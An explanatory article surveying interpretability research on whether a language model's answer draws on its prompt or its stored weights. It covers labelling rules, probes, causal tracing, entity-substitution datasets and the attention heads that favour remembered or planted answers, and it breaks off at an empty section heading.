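# How researchers establish whether a language model's answer came from its prompt or from its weights

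## What it means for an answer to come from the prompt or from the weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its answer to a question can draw on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives for that question and often includes a passage fetched by a search system. It can also draw on the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the network predicted its training text well. Researchers use "contextual knowledge" for what a model can read from the prompt, and "parametric knowledge", or more loosely "memory", for what it can produce from the weights without help from the prompt.

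People who give documents to a model usually want answers from those documents. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, start from the case of Air Canada, which was held responsible for a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A reply taken from the airline's policy and one generated from the model's memory could have looked the same to that customer. Several research groups have therefore looked for a source signal, a quantity inside the model that differs between the two kinds of answer. To test such a signal, they need answers already correctly labelled "prompt" or "memory", and those labels are hard to get.

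### One question and four prompts

Suppose the question is "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and the prompt includes an accurate passage that names the city. The model answers "Paris". Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, point out that this answer could come from recall, from the passage, or from a mixture of both. Collecting more questions of this kind doesn't help, because each answer would have the same possible sources.

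Asking a model where its answer came from doesn't settle the question either. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had models name the source of an answer the models had just given. When the answer was "Paris", for the capital of France, the models named the document if it supported the answer, and their own knowledge if it was about something else. A model could produce the same reports by tracking whether supporting evidence was present, regardless of whether it had used that evidence. The paper leaves open how far its models were doing this.

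Researchers can separate the two sources by changing the prompt. They can rewrite a passage about the Eiffel Tower so that it places the tower in Rome, which makes reading and recall lead to different answers. Monea and colleagues did this for thousands of facts in a dataset named Fakepedia. Researchers can also ask about a made-up tower, say the Torre Velmari, and supply a passage that places it in Rome, since training cannot have taught the model where it stands. Or they can keep the true passage about the Eiffel Tower but delete the city wherever it appears, so that "Paris" can only come from the weights.

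### Three rules for attaching the label

Labelling by match compares the model's answer with the answer planted in the passage and the one the model gives from memory. With the Rome passage, "Rome" is labelled "prompt" and "Paris" is labelled "memory", but "Naples" matches neither. Monea and colleagues count every answer other than the planted one as a failure to use the passage, so they group "Naples" with "Paris" even though "Naples" is not the remembered fact. Brink and colleagues, who use prompts of this type for a comparison, ignore answers that match neither candidate.

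Labelling by availability fixes the label before the model answers, by setting up the question so that only one source could supply the answer. The invented tower example is labelled "prompt" and the deleted city example is labelled "memory". These labels are correct only if the other source really was unavailable. Brink and colleagues delete from the passage the names the model knows and leave in the names it doesn't. To find out which names it knows, they first test each one without the passage in three prompt formats, and count it as known if the model produces it in any of the three.

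Labelling by intervention means running the model again with one source removed or altered and checking whether the answer changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) give an exact version in *Did the Model Use That?*. The model answers once with a piece of information present, then four times with it withheld. The piece is influential if the original answer agrees with it and at most one of the four later answers does. It is non-influential if the original answer disagrees with it, or if three or more of the later answers agree with it. Cases in between get no score. When the prompt held only one passage, withholding it leaves the bare question, so "influential" means "prompt" and "non-influential" roughly means "memory". The second match is rough because influence in this sense, as Zhou and colleagues put it, "measures dependence, not internal reliance".

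The rules do not always agree, even on one tower:

| What the prompt holds | Answer | By match | By availability | By intervention (passage removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True passage, city named | Paris | no label: both candidates are "Paris" | no label: both sources have it | memory |
| Passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome | Rome | prompt | no label | prompt |
| Passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome | Paris | memory | no label | memory |
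| Passage places the Torre Velmari in Rome | Rome | no label: nothing remembered to compare | prompt | prompt, unless the name alone yields "Rome" |
| True passage, city deleted | Paris | no label: nothing planted | memory | memory, unless the bare question fails |

The top row is a problem because a model might copy "Paris" from the passage and still get the label "memory", since it would have given the same answer without the passage. Zhou and colleagues tested how well agreement indicates dependence, using suggestions from a user instead of passages. They counted an answer as dependent on the suggestion whenever the two agreed, then scored that rule against their removal test. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, where guessing scores 0.5. The rule scored 0.76 to 0.89 overall, but fell to near chance for correct suggestions on the Qwen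 models. The good overall score came from wrong suggestions, which models seldom adopt unless the suggestion influenced them. Checking for a match and intervening on the prompt therefore mostly give the same result when the planted answer is false, which is a good reason to plant false answers.

The "unless" clauses matter too. "Torre Velmari" sounds Italian, so a model might guess Rome three times out of four without the passage. Its answer would then have an availability label of "prompt" but an intervention label of "memory". A passage with the city deleted may still mention the Seine. A model that recalled "Paris" in only one of the three test formats might need that hint, in which case removing the whole passage would change its answer.

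Deleting a passage removes the facts in it, but also any effect that simply having a passage in the prompt has on recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 finding, from six models, that an added passage led models to disregard the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Its example is a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*, preceded by a passage on medieval poetry. If a researcher deletes the true Eiffel Tower passage, the model probably still answers "Paris", so the original answer is labeled "memory". If the researcher replaces the passage with the one on poetry instead, recall may fail, and the same original answer is labeled "prompt".

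Researchers using any of the three rules work from outside the network, inferring the route an answer took through it rather than observing that route. A source signal is supposed to track the route from inside.

### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network holds a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token's position and updates it layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in each layer as two additions. With *h* for the vectors entering the layer, and leaving out some rescaling:

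*h′* = *h* + attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h′* + feed-forward(*h′*)

Since each part only adds to a running total, researchers can separate its contribution from the rest.

The attention part consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and carries a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so whatever a model takes from a passage has to pass through attention heads to reach the position where the answer begins.

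Researchers understand fairly well how some attention heads copy from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. After a sequence [A][B] … [A], the head attends to the earlier [B] and makes [B] more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it. The induction head can then find the position marked with the current token and copy the token there. If a passage contains "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and the prompt ends "The Eiffel Tower is in", this mechanism favours "Rome" without needing any stored knowledge about the tower. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, the models' ability to learn from earlier text dropped sharply. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

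Researchers think feed-forward layers supply stored associations, such as the one from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposes that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve the fact at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt. Attention heads are therefore also active during recall, so their activity alone does not show that an answer came from a passage in the prompt.

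### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum and a threshold. Researchers record a model's activations, the vectors described above, for answers with known labels, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it, and the probe may have picked up something else that correlates with the label.

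A transformer's last step turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to vectors from earlier layers and needs no training. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At the token "Tower" in layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Later layers can still overwrite what the lens shows.

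Causal tracing intervenes, and it takes three runs. Meng and colleagues illustrate them with "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they record every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the subject's tokens, so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one recorded state back. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run is that state's indirect effect.

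Over 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring one feed-forward contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention contribution recovered only 1.6. This difference provides much of the support for the idea that these feed-forward layers recall facts. It is doubtful how precisely the method locates a stored fact, because a layer's causal tracing effect barely predicts how well an edit to that layer will insert a new fact.

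Researchers ablate part of a model, such as one attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or an average value, then measure how much worse the model does. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the drop in performance with the drop from ablating random parts of the same size. A large drop is evidence that the model needed the part, but the lack of a drop is weaker evidence that it didn't, because another part may do the same job.

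### The stock of facts

Many of the tests start from facts written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris*. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a widely used collection for checking whether models give the same answer to reworded prompts. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, for example "*X* originally aired on *Y*" and "*X* premiered on *Y*", and takes its subjects and objects from T-REx, a dataset that matches knowledge-base facts with Wikipedia abstracts. BERT-large, an early language model, gave the same answer for only 61% of pairs of reworded prompts, so whether a model appears to remember a fact depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

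Meng and colleagues built CounterFact on ParaRel to test edits to a model's weights. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true object with a false one to which the model initially assigns a lower probability. A record also contains what a Rome-style prompt requires, which is a subject, an object the model may remember and a false one to plant. Fakepedia derives from ParaRel too. When two studies that use these collections agree, the agreement may partly reflect the kind of fact they both test, which has a subject with a Wikipedia entry and a short answer.

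### What a confound does to a score

A confound is a property that differs between the "prompt" and "memory" examples along with the source. Fame is an obvious candidate, since models remember famous things better. Here are invented counts for a test set of 200 answers:

| Source label | Famous subject | Obscure subject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Prompt | 10 | 90 | 100 |

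A detector that registers only fame, and outputs "memory" for every famous subject and "prompt" for every obscure one, can score well with no information about the source. If 90 of 200 answers are about famous subjects and came from memory, and another 90 are about obscure subjects and came from the prompt, it gets 180 right, a score of 90%. With 50 answers in each of the four combinations of fame and source, it would get 100 right, which is chance. A detector that tracked the source would score the same on both sets.

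Scoring the probe separately on famous and obscure subjects takes less work than rebuilding the test set. Among the 100 famous subjects, the fame detector gets all 90 "memory" answers right and all 10 "prompt" answers wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. It also scores 50% on the obscure subjects. Retraining the probe on randomly shuffled labels, a standard control that Barez and colleagues describe, would not expose the problem. That control catches probes flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, and a probe that detects fame would fail on shuffled labels just as one that detects the answer's source would.

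Brink and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the label from the passages' text alone, without the model's activations. These reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy-like score averaged over the two classes, with guessing near 0.5) of 0.65 to 0.67. "Prompt" passages more often used wording such as "born in" and "towns", while "memory" passages more often mentioned countries and nationalities. Probes on the activations scored between 0.84 and 0.96, well above the text-only classifiers. However, a text-only classifier may miss how familiar a name is to the model being tested, because the text may reveal little about it, and a probe could still detect that familiarity from the activations.

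## Replacing the answer in a real passage

The passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is an example of entity substitution. A researcher replaces the name that answers the question in a real passage with another name and leaves the rest of the text alone. The survey *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) describes this as the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge. Much of the later work builds on a procedure that Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021).

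### Swapping one name

The procedure needs a dataset in which each question comes with its answer and a passage containing that answer. In one example, the question is whom the US fought in the First World War, the answer is "Germany", and the passage describes the American declaration of war in April 1917.

1. Software for recognising names picks out the questions whose answer is a person, an organisation, a location, a date or a number. The rest drop out.
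2. The program replaces every mention of the answer in the passage. The US now declares war on Taiwan.
3. The model receives the altered passage with the original question.
4. The researchers sort the reply. "Germany" counts as the original answer, "Taiwan" as the substitute, and anything else as "other".

This is labelling by match: "Taiwan" gets the label "prompt" and "Germany" gets the label "memory".

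Longpre and colleagues give the example question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose answer is "Saint Peter". They used four methods to choose the name that replaces the answer in a passage. They graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind for whether the name fitted grammatically, and unaltered passages scored 98%.

| Policy | Where the new name comes from | Example | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
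| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type elsewhere in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type elsewhere in the dataset | the United Nations | 16% |

An alias creates no conflict, so it shows how much a harmless change disturbs the model. Type swaps are nonsense on purpose.

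To summarise the replies, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorization ratio. With *p*(original) and *p*(substitute) for the shares of replies that give each answer,

*M* = *p*(original) / (*p*(original) + *p*(substitute))

The researchers compute this ratio only over questions that the model answered correctly with the true passage. Suppose there are 1,000 such questions, and with the altered passages the model gives 200 original answers, 500 substitutes and 300 other answers. The ratio is 200/(200 + 500), or about 29%. It would also be 29% with 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 930 others, so the ratio is of little use without the share of other answers.

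### How often models kept the old answer

For most of the experiments, Longpre and colleagues trained the language model T5 on real Google searches from the Natural Questions dataset, with one retrieved passage per question. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Its memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not.

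Judging by that gap, much of the "memory" in this experiment seems to be memory of the question-answering training rather than of the much larger body of text that T5 had seen before. The filter also allows another explanation for the 1.5%. A model can answer correctly with the true passage just by reading it, so for unfamiliar answers the weights may have contained nothing to compete with the substitute.

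On familiar questions and answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose when the training passages came from a worse search system. A model that could only select a span of text from the passage had a ratio near zero, as expected, but on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, at least 15% of its replies were "other".

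Longpre and colleagues read 40 of T5's "other" replies to corpus substitutions. In 47.5% of them, the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage. Another 20% were variants of the original or the substitute that exact matching had missed, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". In one passage, the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" had been changed to "Chile", and the model replied "the oiled bird". The true answer is "the crazy chicken", so the reply matches neither source, though both may have influenced it.

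After Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to the training set, the ratio on familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and accuracy on unaltered questions with new answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

### Asking one model for both answers

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of training to make T5 give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. The training questions came with the true passage, a passage with the answer replaced, a random passage or no passage. The target for the memory answer was always the original answer. The target for the passage answer was the name the passage supported, or "unanswerable" if the passage was random or missing.

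On substituted passages the largest model gave the planted name as its passage answer 84.91% of the time, and its two answers were identical in only 18.46% of cases. By that measure it had separated the sources fairly well. But an answer that came only from the weights should not depend on the passage at all, and this one did. The same 1,365 questions produced these results:

| Passage in the prompt | "Memory" answer correct |
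|---|---|
| True | 74.87% |
| Substituted | 44.69% |
| None | 31.14% |
| Random | 30.18% |

The model could reach the top figure by copying, because training rewarded it for giving the same answer twice when the passage was true. The substituted passages no longer contained the original answer, yet they still raised accuracy by 13.6 points over no passage. Random passages did not produce this gain, so it came from the content of the substituted passages. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the model learned to use "hints" in them.

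The model also sometimes gave names from the passage as its "memory" answer. For example, when a passage credited psychoanalysis to Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud, the model gave Remak as both answers. A detector that used this model's "memory" answers as training examples would therefore be trained partly on answers copied from the passage.

### Following the new name through a network

A swap can also serve as a controlled intervention, since the two versions of a passage differ only in one name. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, used swaps this way on ATLAS, a model trained together with the search system that supplies its documents. Most of their passages were single sentences built from templates, such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]". They kept only questions that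 ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the passage, so the true answer was available from the weights.

Their outcome measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

*Y* = log( *P*(planted name) / *P*(true answer) )

The total effect of the swap is *Y* with the altered passage minus *Y* with the true one. As an invented example, suppose the true passage gives the planted name a probability of 0.02 and the true answer 0.80, so *Y* is about −3.7. If the altered passage changes these to 0.90 and 0.05, *Y* is about 2.9 and the total effect is 6.6. If the model's answer did not depend on the passage, the effect would be near zero.

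Farahani and Johansson used causal tracing to find where the effect arises. They inserted single states from the run on the altered passage into the run on the true one and measured the indirect effect as the rise in *Y*. If an inserted state moved the probabilities in the example to 0.10 and 0.60, its indirect effect would be 1.9.

ATLAS mostly copied from the passage. Nearly all of the indirect effect came from the positions of the swapped name, while positions holding the subject or the relation ("capital of") contributed almost nothing. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had larger effects than attention. Farahani and Johansson think these layers convert the name into a form that the part of ATLAS that writes the answer can use. Meng and colleagues had traced recall to middle feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL. Although the two models are built differently, the ATLAS result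 shows that activity in such layers is not a reliable sign that an answer came from the weights.

In another experiment, Farahani and Johansson kept the planted name in the passage and added noise to either the subject or the relation. The subject and the relation had similar effects on whether ATLAS used the passage, mostly in early layers, before the planted name became important. The researchers interpret this to mean that ATLAS first checks whether the passage is relevant, then copies from it. The copying results were similar on documents that ATLAS's own search system had retrieved.

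The relevance check can be crude. Asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS answered "Milan" with probability 0.95 when the passage called Milan the capital of Sweden, and with probability 0.98 when the passage said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden. When the words "in Sweden" were removed, it went back to "Stockholm". Both "Milan" answers took the name from the passage, so the label "prompt" is correct in that sense, but only the first passage supported the answer.

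### What the altered passage gives away

A worse problem with the label "memory" is that it is justified only if the altered passage contains nothing pointing to the original answer, and a program that replaces only the name can't guarantee that. After the swap in the heaven example, Mary Quant still holds the "keys to the kingdom". One of the passages in *DisentQA* has Brazil bordering Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Russia and Belarus, which are the countries that border Ukraine. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave ChatGPT a text in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument among its landmarks, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

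Such an answer draws on both sources. The model has to know something about Ukraine to get from the list of neighbours to the name, but it might not have produced the name without the list. Labelling by match counts the answer as "memory", even though removing the passage might change it. The 13.6-point gain in *DisentQA*, about one question in seven, suggests that this is common, at least in a model trained to give a memory answer.

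Swaps also damage the text. A 2022 study cited by Shaier and colleagues noted that substitution can break a passage's grammar, and *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of this type, leaves pronouns and abbreviations for the old name unchanged. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023) point out in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models* that a swap may change a date of birth but not the date of death or the person's age. Other passages are grammatical but absurd, like the one on El Pollo Loco. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name in familiar questions, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. They thought this was partly good, since a model should have some resistance to obvious nonsense.

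Clumsy wording is a confound for a source detector. If a model follows smooth passages but answers from memory when the passage is clumsy, most "memory" examples will contain clumsy text, and a probe that detects only clumsiness will score well. Researchers could check for this as they would for fame, by having people grade the passages for clumsiness and scoring the probe separately within each grade.

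Better editing removes some of the damage. Shaier and colleagues blanked out the answer and let a small language model fill the gap, which favours words that fit the sentence. *COFFEQA* (2026) instructs a model to change the answer and any words that depend on it grammatically, and to leave everything else unchanged. That should fix a stray "she", but it would leave in clues like the Washington Monument. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) replace every name in the question and the passage with an invented one, which removes both the clue and the remembered answer.

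### Having a model write the false passage

Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch instead of editing real ones. They first asked each model a question without any passage and recorded its answer and a short explanation. They then picked a different answer of the same type and told ChatGPT to write evidence for it. A separate classifier checked that each text supported its answer. The model also had to repeat its original answer when shown its own explanation. Of 14,267 questions in PopQA, a collection about entities of varying fame, 7,949 passed these checks when ChatGPT was the model being tested.

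The researchers also made substituted passages by swapping the name in the model's own explanation. The models tended to give the remembered answer when they were shown these passages, but on the same questions they mostly gave the planted answer when the passage was written by ChatGPT. In a version with two written passages, both false, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and it ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across eight models. So a large part of the tendency to give remembered answers in substitution studies depended on how the researchers made the passage.

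Coherence alone may not explain the change. A passage written to support a false answer is smoother than an edited one, but it also contains an argument for the answer. Xie and colleagues found that this argument matters when ChatGPT sees evidence for both sides. ChatGPT chose the planted answer 56.7% of the time when a full passage supported it, and 18.8% when the bare answer replaced the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared one-sentence false statements with coherent passages of about 120 tokens. The passages raised the probability of the planted answer in all 31 models, by 0.01 to 0.57 with a median of 0.19, but they were longer as well as more coherent.

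Written passages also leave flawed items among the remaining "memory" answers. Xie and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which a model kept its remembered answer despite a written passage that contradicted it. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the planted answer contradicted common sense, or the question itself suggested the answer. If these cases were used to test a detector, the flawed items would again be concentrated in one class, this time the "memory" class.

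Generated text also has its own style. If a test set pairs "memory" answers with Wikipedia passages and "prompt" answers with passages by ChatGPT, a probe can learn to recognise ChatGPT's style instead of where the answer came from. Using one model to write both true and false passages helps, but perhaps not enough, because their tone can still differ. In one pair from Xie and colleagues, both written by ChatGPT, the true passage explains why Paris became the capital of the Kingdom of France. The false passage sounds more argumentative, insisting that Néma is the capital and appealing to an official government website.

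Köksal and colleagues tested how much the style of generated text matters, though in training rather than source detection. They had PaLM 2 write 24 passages with answers for each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They discarded true answers and answers that the passage did not support, which left 19,327 false examples, named CF-TriviaQA. As a control, they made a set of similar size from PaLM 2's true passages. A T5 model trained on the original TriviaQA scored 62.4 on other question-answering datasets, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. Adding the generated true passages raised the score to 63.6, and adding the false ones raised it to 65.7. True passages alone therefore produced about a third of the improvement seen with false ones. Detector studies could use the same control by including generated passages that agree with the model's memory.

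CF-TriviaQA is harder to use for source labels than for training. Some of its "false" answers are correct. For example, Niger and Tunisia are both correct answers to a question that asks for a country bordering Algeria and Libya. Other answers are mistakes that language models are likely to make. PaLM 2 generated "Judy Blume" as the author of a list of novels by Shirley Conran, probably because both wrote a book called *Tiger Eyes*. Another model might make the same mistake without a passage. If it then gave that answer with the passage, the answer would be labeled "prompt" even though the model's weights could have supplied it. First asking the model each question without the passage would catch such cases.

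### What predicts whether a model follows

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tries to explain why models often kept their remembered answers in 2021 studies but usually followed the passage in 2023 ones. It attributes the difference to the coherence of the false passage, and reports that models kept 47% of answers from memory in Longpre and colleagues but followed the passage 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues. The 96% fits ChatGPT's result with two false passages, though GPT-4 and PaLM 2 kept their remembered answers more often. The 47% does not match the results in Longpre and colleagues, where the main ratios run from 1.5% to 29.5%, with 50% or more for the largest model on familiar questions. The nearest figure there is 47.5%, the share of sampled "other" replies that T5 had made up. Xie and colleagues found the contrast within the same models, so its direction still holds,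 but its size is uncertain.

The study tested five models on one-sentence false statements about 450 PopQA questions, but did not vary the statements' coherence. When the statement came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it less often, at 72.0% for the most famous subjects. Some of its resistance came from absurd statements, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul, so a well-formed sentence can apparently be as implausible as a bad swap.

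Models followed the document less often when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, and the subject's fame then mattered more. Claude followed 95.3% of the statements about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about famous ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 94.6% and 71.0%. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for famous subjects, but its results table gives that number for obscure ones.) The instruction had the largest effect. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge with the same document in view.

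At these rates, labelling by match leaves too few "memory" answers to test a detector on. If GPT-5.5 follows 98.4% of 450 statements, only about seven answers could be labelled "memory". Having the model commit to an answer first yields more, but they come disproportionately from famous subjects. Changing the instruction yields plenty, and makes nearly all of Claude's answers "memory" answers. But every "memory" prompt then tells the model to use its own knowledge, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting that instruction.

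## One-sentence contradictions and the attention heads they single out

Smaller and older models keep their remembered answers more often than GPT-5.5 or Claude does, so researchers can collect many answers from memory and many from the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used such models to look for individual attention heads that push an answer towards one source or the other. The model receives a one-sentence false passage and a question, "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and continues the text.

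### A false capital for every country

Yu and colleagues label answers by match, counting a continuation that contains "London" as an in-context answer and one that contains "Warsaw" as a memorized answer. They created 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries, plus six alternative names, with other countries' capitals.

Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. The version with 1.4 billion parameters gave the remembered capital 43% of the time and the planted one 26%. That leaves 31% of answers with neither city, although the paper elsewhere puts this share at 20% or less.

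Because the training text is public, Yu and colleagues could count how many of its 210 million documents mention each name. Pythia gave the remembered capital more often for countries that the text mentions often. It gave the planted capital more often when that city was rarely mentioned, like Palikir, than when it was common, like Beijing, however often the text mentions the country. Larger models gave the remembered capital more often, starting with the most frequently mentioned countries.

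*Memory vs. Context?* repeated this experiment on 31 models and found a clear effect of the country's frequency in 17 of them. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed almost no effect. In the models that do show it, the country's fame is again a confound. The planted city is another, because "prompt" answers contain more obscure names.

### What one head adds to each answer

To find heads that favour one source, Yu and colleagues measured how much each head adds to the score of each city. Let *z* be a head's output at the last position of the prompt, *W* the matrix that converts this output into the model's main vector, and *u*(word) the vector that the model's last step uses to score a word. The head's contribution to the choice between the two cities is

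*c* = *zW* · *u*(London) − *zW* · *u*(Warsaw)

A positive *c* favours the planted answer and a negative *c* favours the remembered one. Yu and colleagues calculated *c* for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B on 100 prompts that had produced planted answers and 100 that had produced remembered ones. They drew ten prompts of each kind from every tenth of the frequency range, so common names could not explain a difference between the two groups, at least by their measure of frequency.

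Next, they multiplied the output of the most promising heads by a constant and counted the answers again. The largest effect came from head 7 in layer 15, which they call a memory head. With a multiplier of −0.7, remembered answers fell from 43% to 4% and planted answers rose from 26% to 86.2% over the full set of prompts (the paper's abstract gives 88%). The frequency effects also disappeared.

Other changes had much smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised remembered answers only to 50%, and strengthening the best in-context head raised planted answers by 12 points.

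A multiplier of −0.7 reverses the sign of everything the head writes, rather than just silencing it, so a head that normally raises the score of "Warsaw" now lowers it. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the choice between the two cities, but it is weaker evidence that the head ordinarily determines that choice.

The head also seems to deal with geography more than with memory in general. Yu and colleagues translated the main directions of its output into words, and many were geographical. When they then used the same multipliers on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer remembered answers and fewer planted ones, and more that matched neither.

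The calculation also doesn't distinguish raising one answer's score from lowering the other's. Suppose one head adds 1.3 to the score of "Warsaw" and leaves "London" unchanged, while another subtracts 1.3 from the score of "London" and leaves "Warsaw" unchanged. Both have a *c* of −1.3, but only the first could be supplying the remembered answer.

### "Factual" heads that lower the false word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that the most important "factual" heads in GPT-2 small work by suppressing the false answer planted in the prompt. The model, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 144 heads in 12 layers. The researchers turned CounterFact records into prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and used 10,000 prompts for each model. GPT-2 small gave the planted word a higher probability than the true one in 96%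 of them, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

Two heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), accounted for about 70% of all the contributions that favoured the true word. Both attended mainly to "Google", like the heads that copy it, although a head that recalls who made the iPhone might be expected to attend to "iPhone". They lowered the score of "Google" more than any other heads in the network and supported the true word less than the average head in their layers.

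Ortu and colleagues strengthened the two heads by multiplying their attention to the planted word by 5, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. The paper reports that the heads work by suppressing the planted word, although it also describes the result as an increase in factual recall.

An earlier study had already examined L10H7 on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe its behaviour in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

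1. Earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared, here "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They measured how far the model's predictions moved (*D*kept), and compared this with the shift from removing the head's whole direct effect (*D*removed). The share explained is

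1 − *D*kept / *D*removed

and it came to 76.9% on a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. L11H10 behaves in a similar way. Most of the text in that collection doesn't contradict anything the model remembers, so L10H7 has a regular job that does not involve choosing between memory and the prompt.

Copy suppression also complicates ablation. If researchers remove a head that copies a word, the suppressing heads suppress that word less, so it regains part of the advantage it lost. In a test where GPT-2 small had to copy the right name from a sentence, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of this kind of compensation. A small drop after an ablation may therefore understate how much a copying head contributed.

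### Planting a true sentence instead

The heads might suppress "Google" because it conflicts with what the model learned about the iPhone, or they might suppress whatever the model is about to copy. To test this, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, replaced the false word with the true one, so that the prompt was a statement that Apple developed the iPhone, followed by a request for the same sentence again.

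Comparing the predictions makes the reason for this control clear. Each row gives the predicted effect of strengthening the heads.

| What the heads might do | Planted word is false | Planted word is true |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the true answer | True answers increase | True answers stay the same or increase |
| Suppress words that conflict with memory | True answers increase | Little changes |
| Suppress any word the model is about to copy | True answers increase | True answers decrease |

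If the prompts contain only false sentences, all three explanations predict the same result, because the planted word is always wrong and anything that works against it also favours the true answer. More prompts of this kind would not have helped to distinguish the explanations.

When the sentences were true, strengthening the heads reduced the number of true answers. GPT-2 small gave the true word less than 90% of the time when Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia-6.9B also gave the true word less than 70% of the time with a multiplier of 10, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also". Strengthening heads that recall facts, or that suppress only falsehoods, should not reduce the number of true answers.

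Extreme multipliers can damage a model's output whatever the head's function, so the researchers also strengthened randomly chosen heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small. With multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the planted word. The comparison used only false sentences and would be more convincing if it included true ones, but it makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the decline.

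### When the subject's name contains the answer

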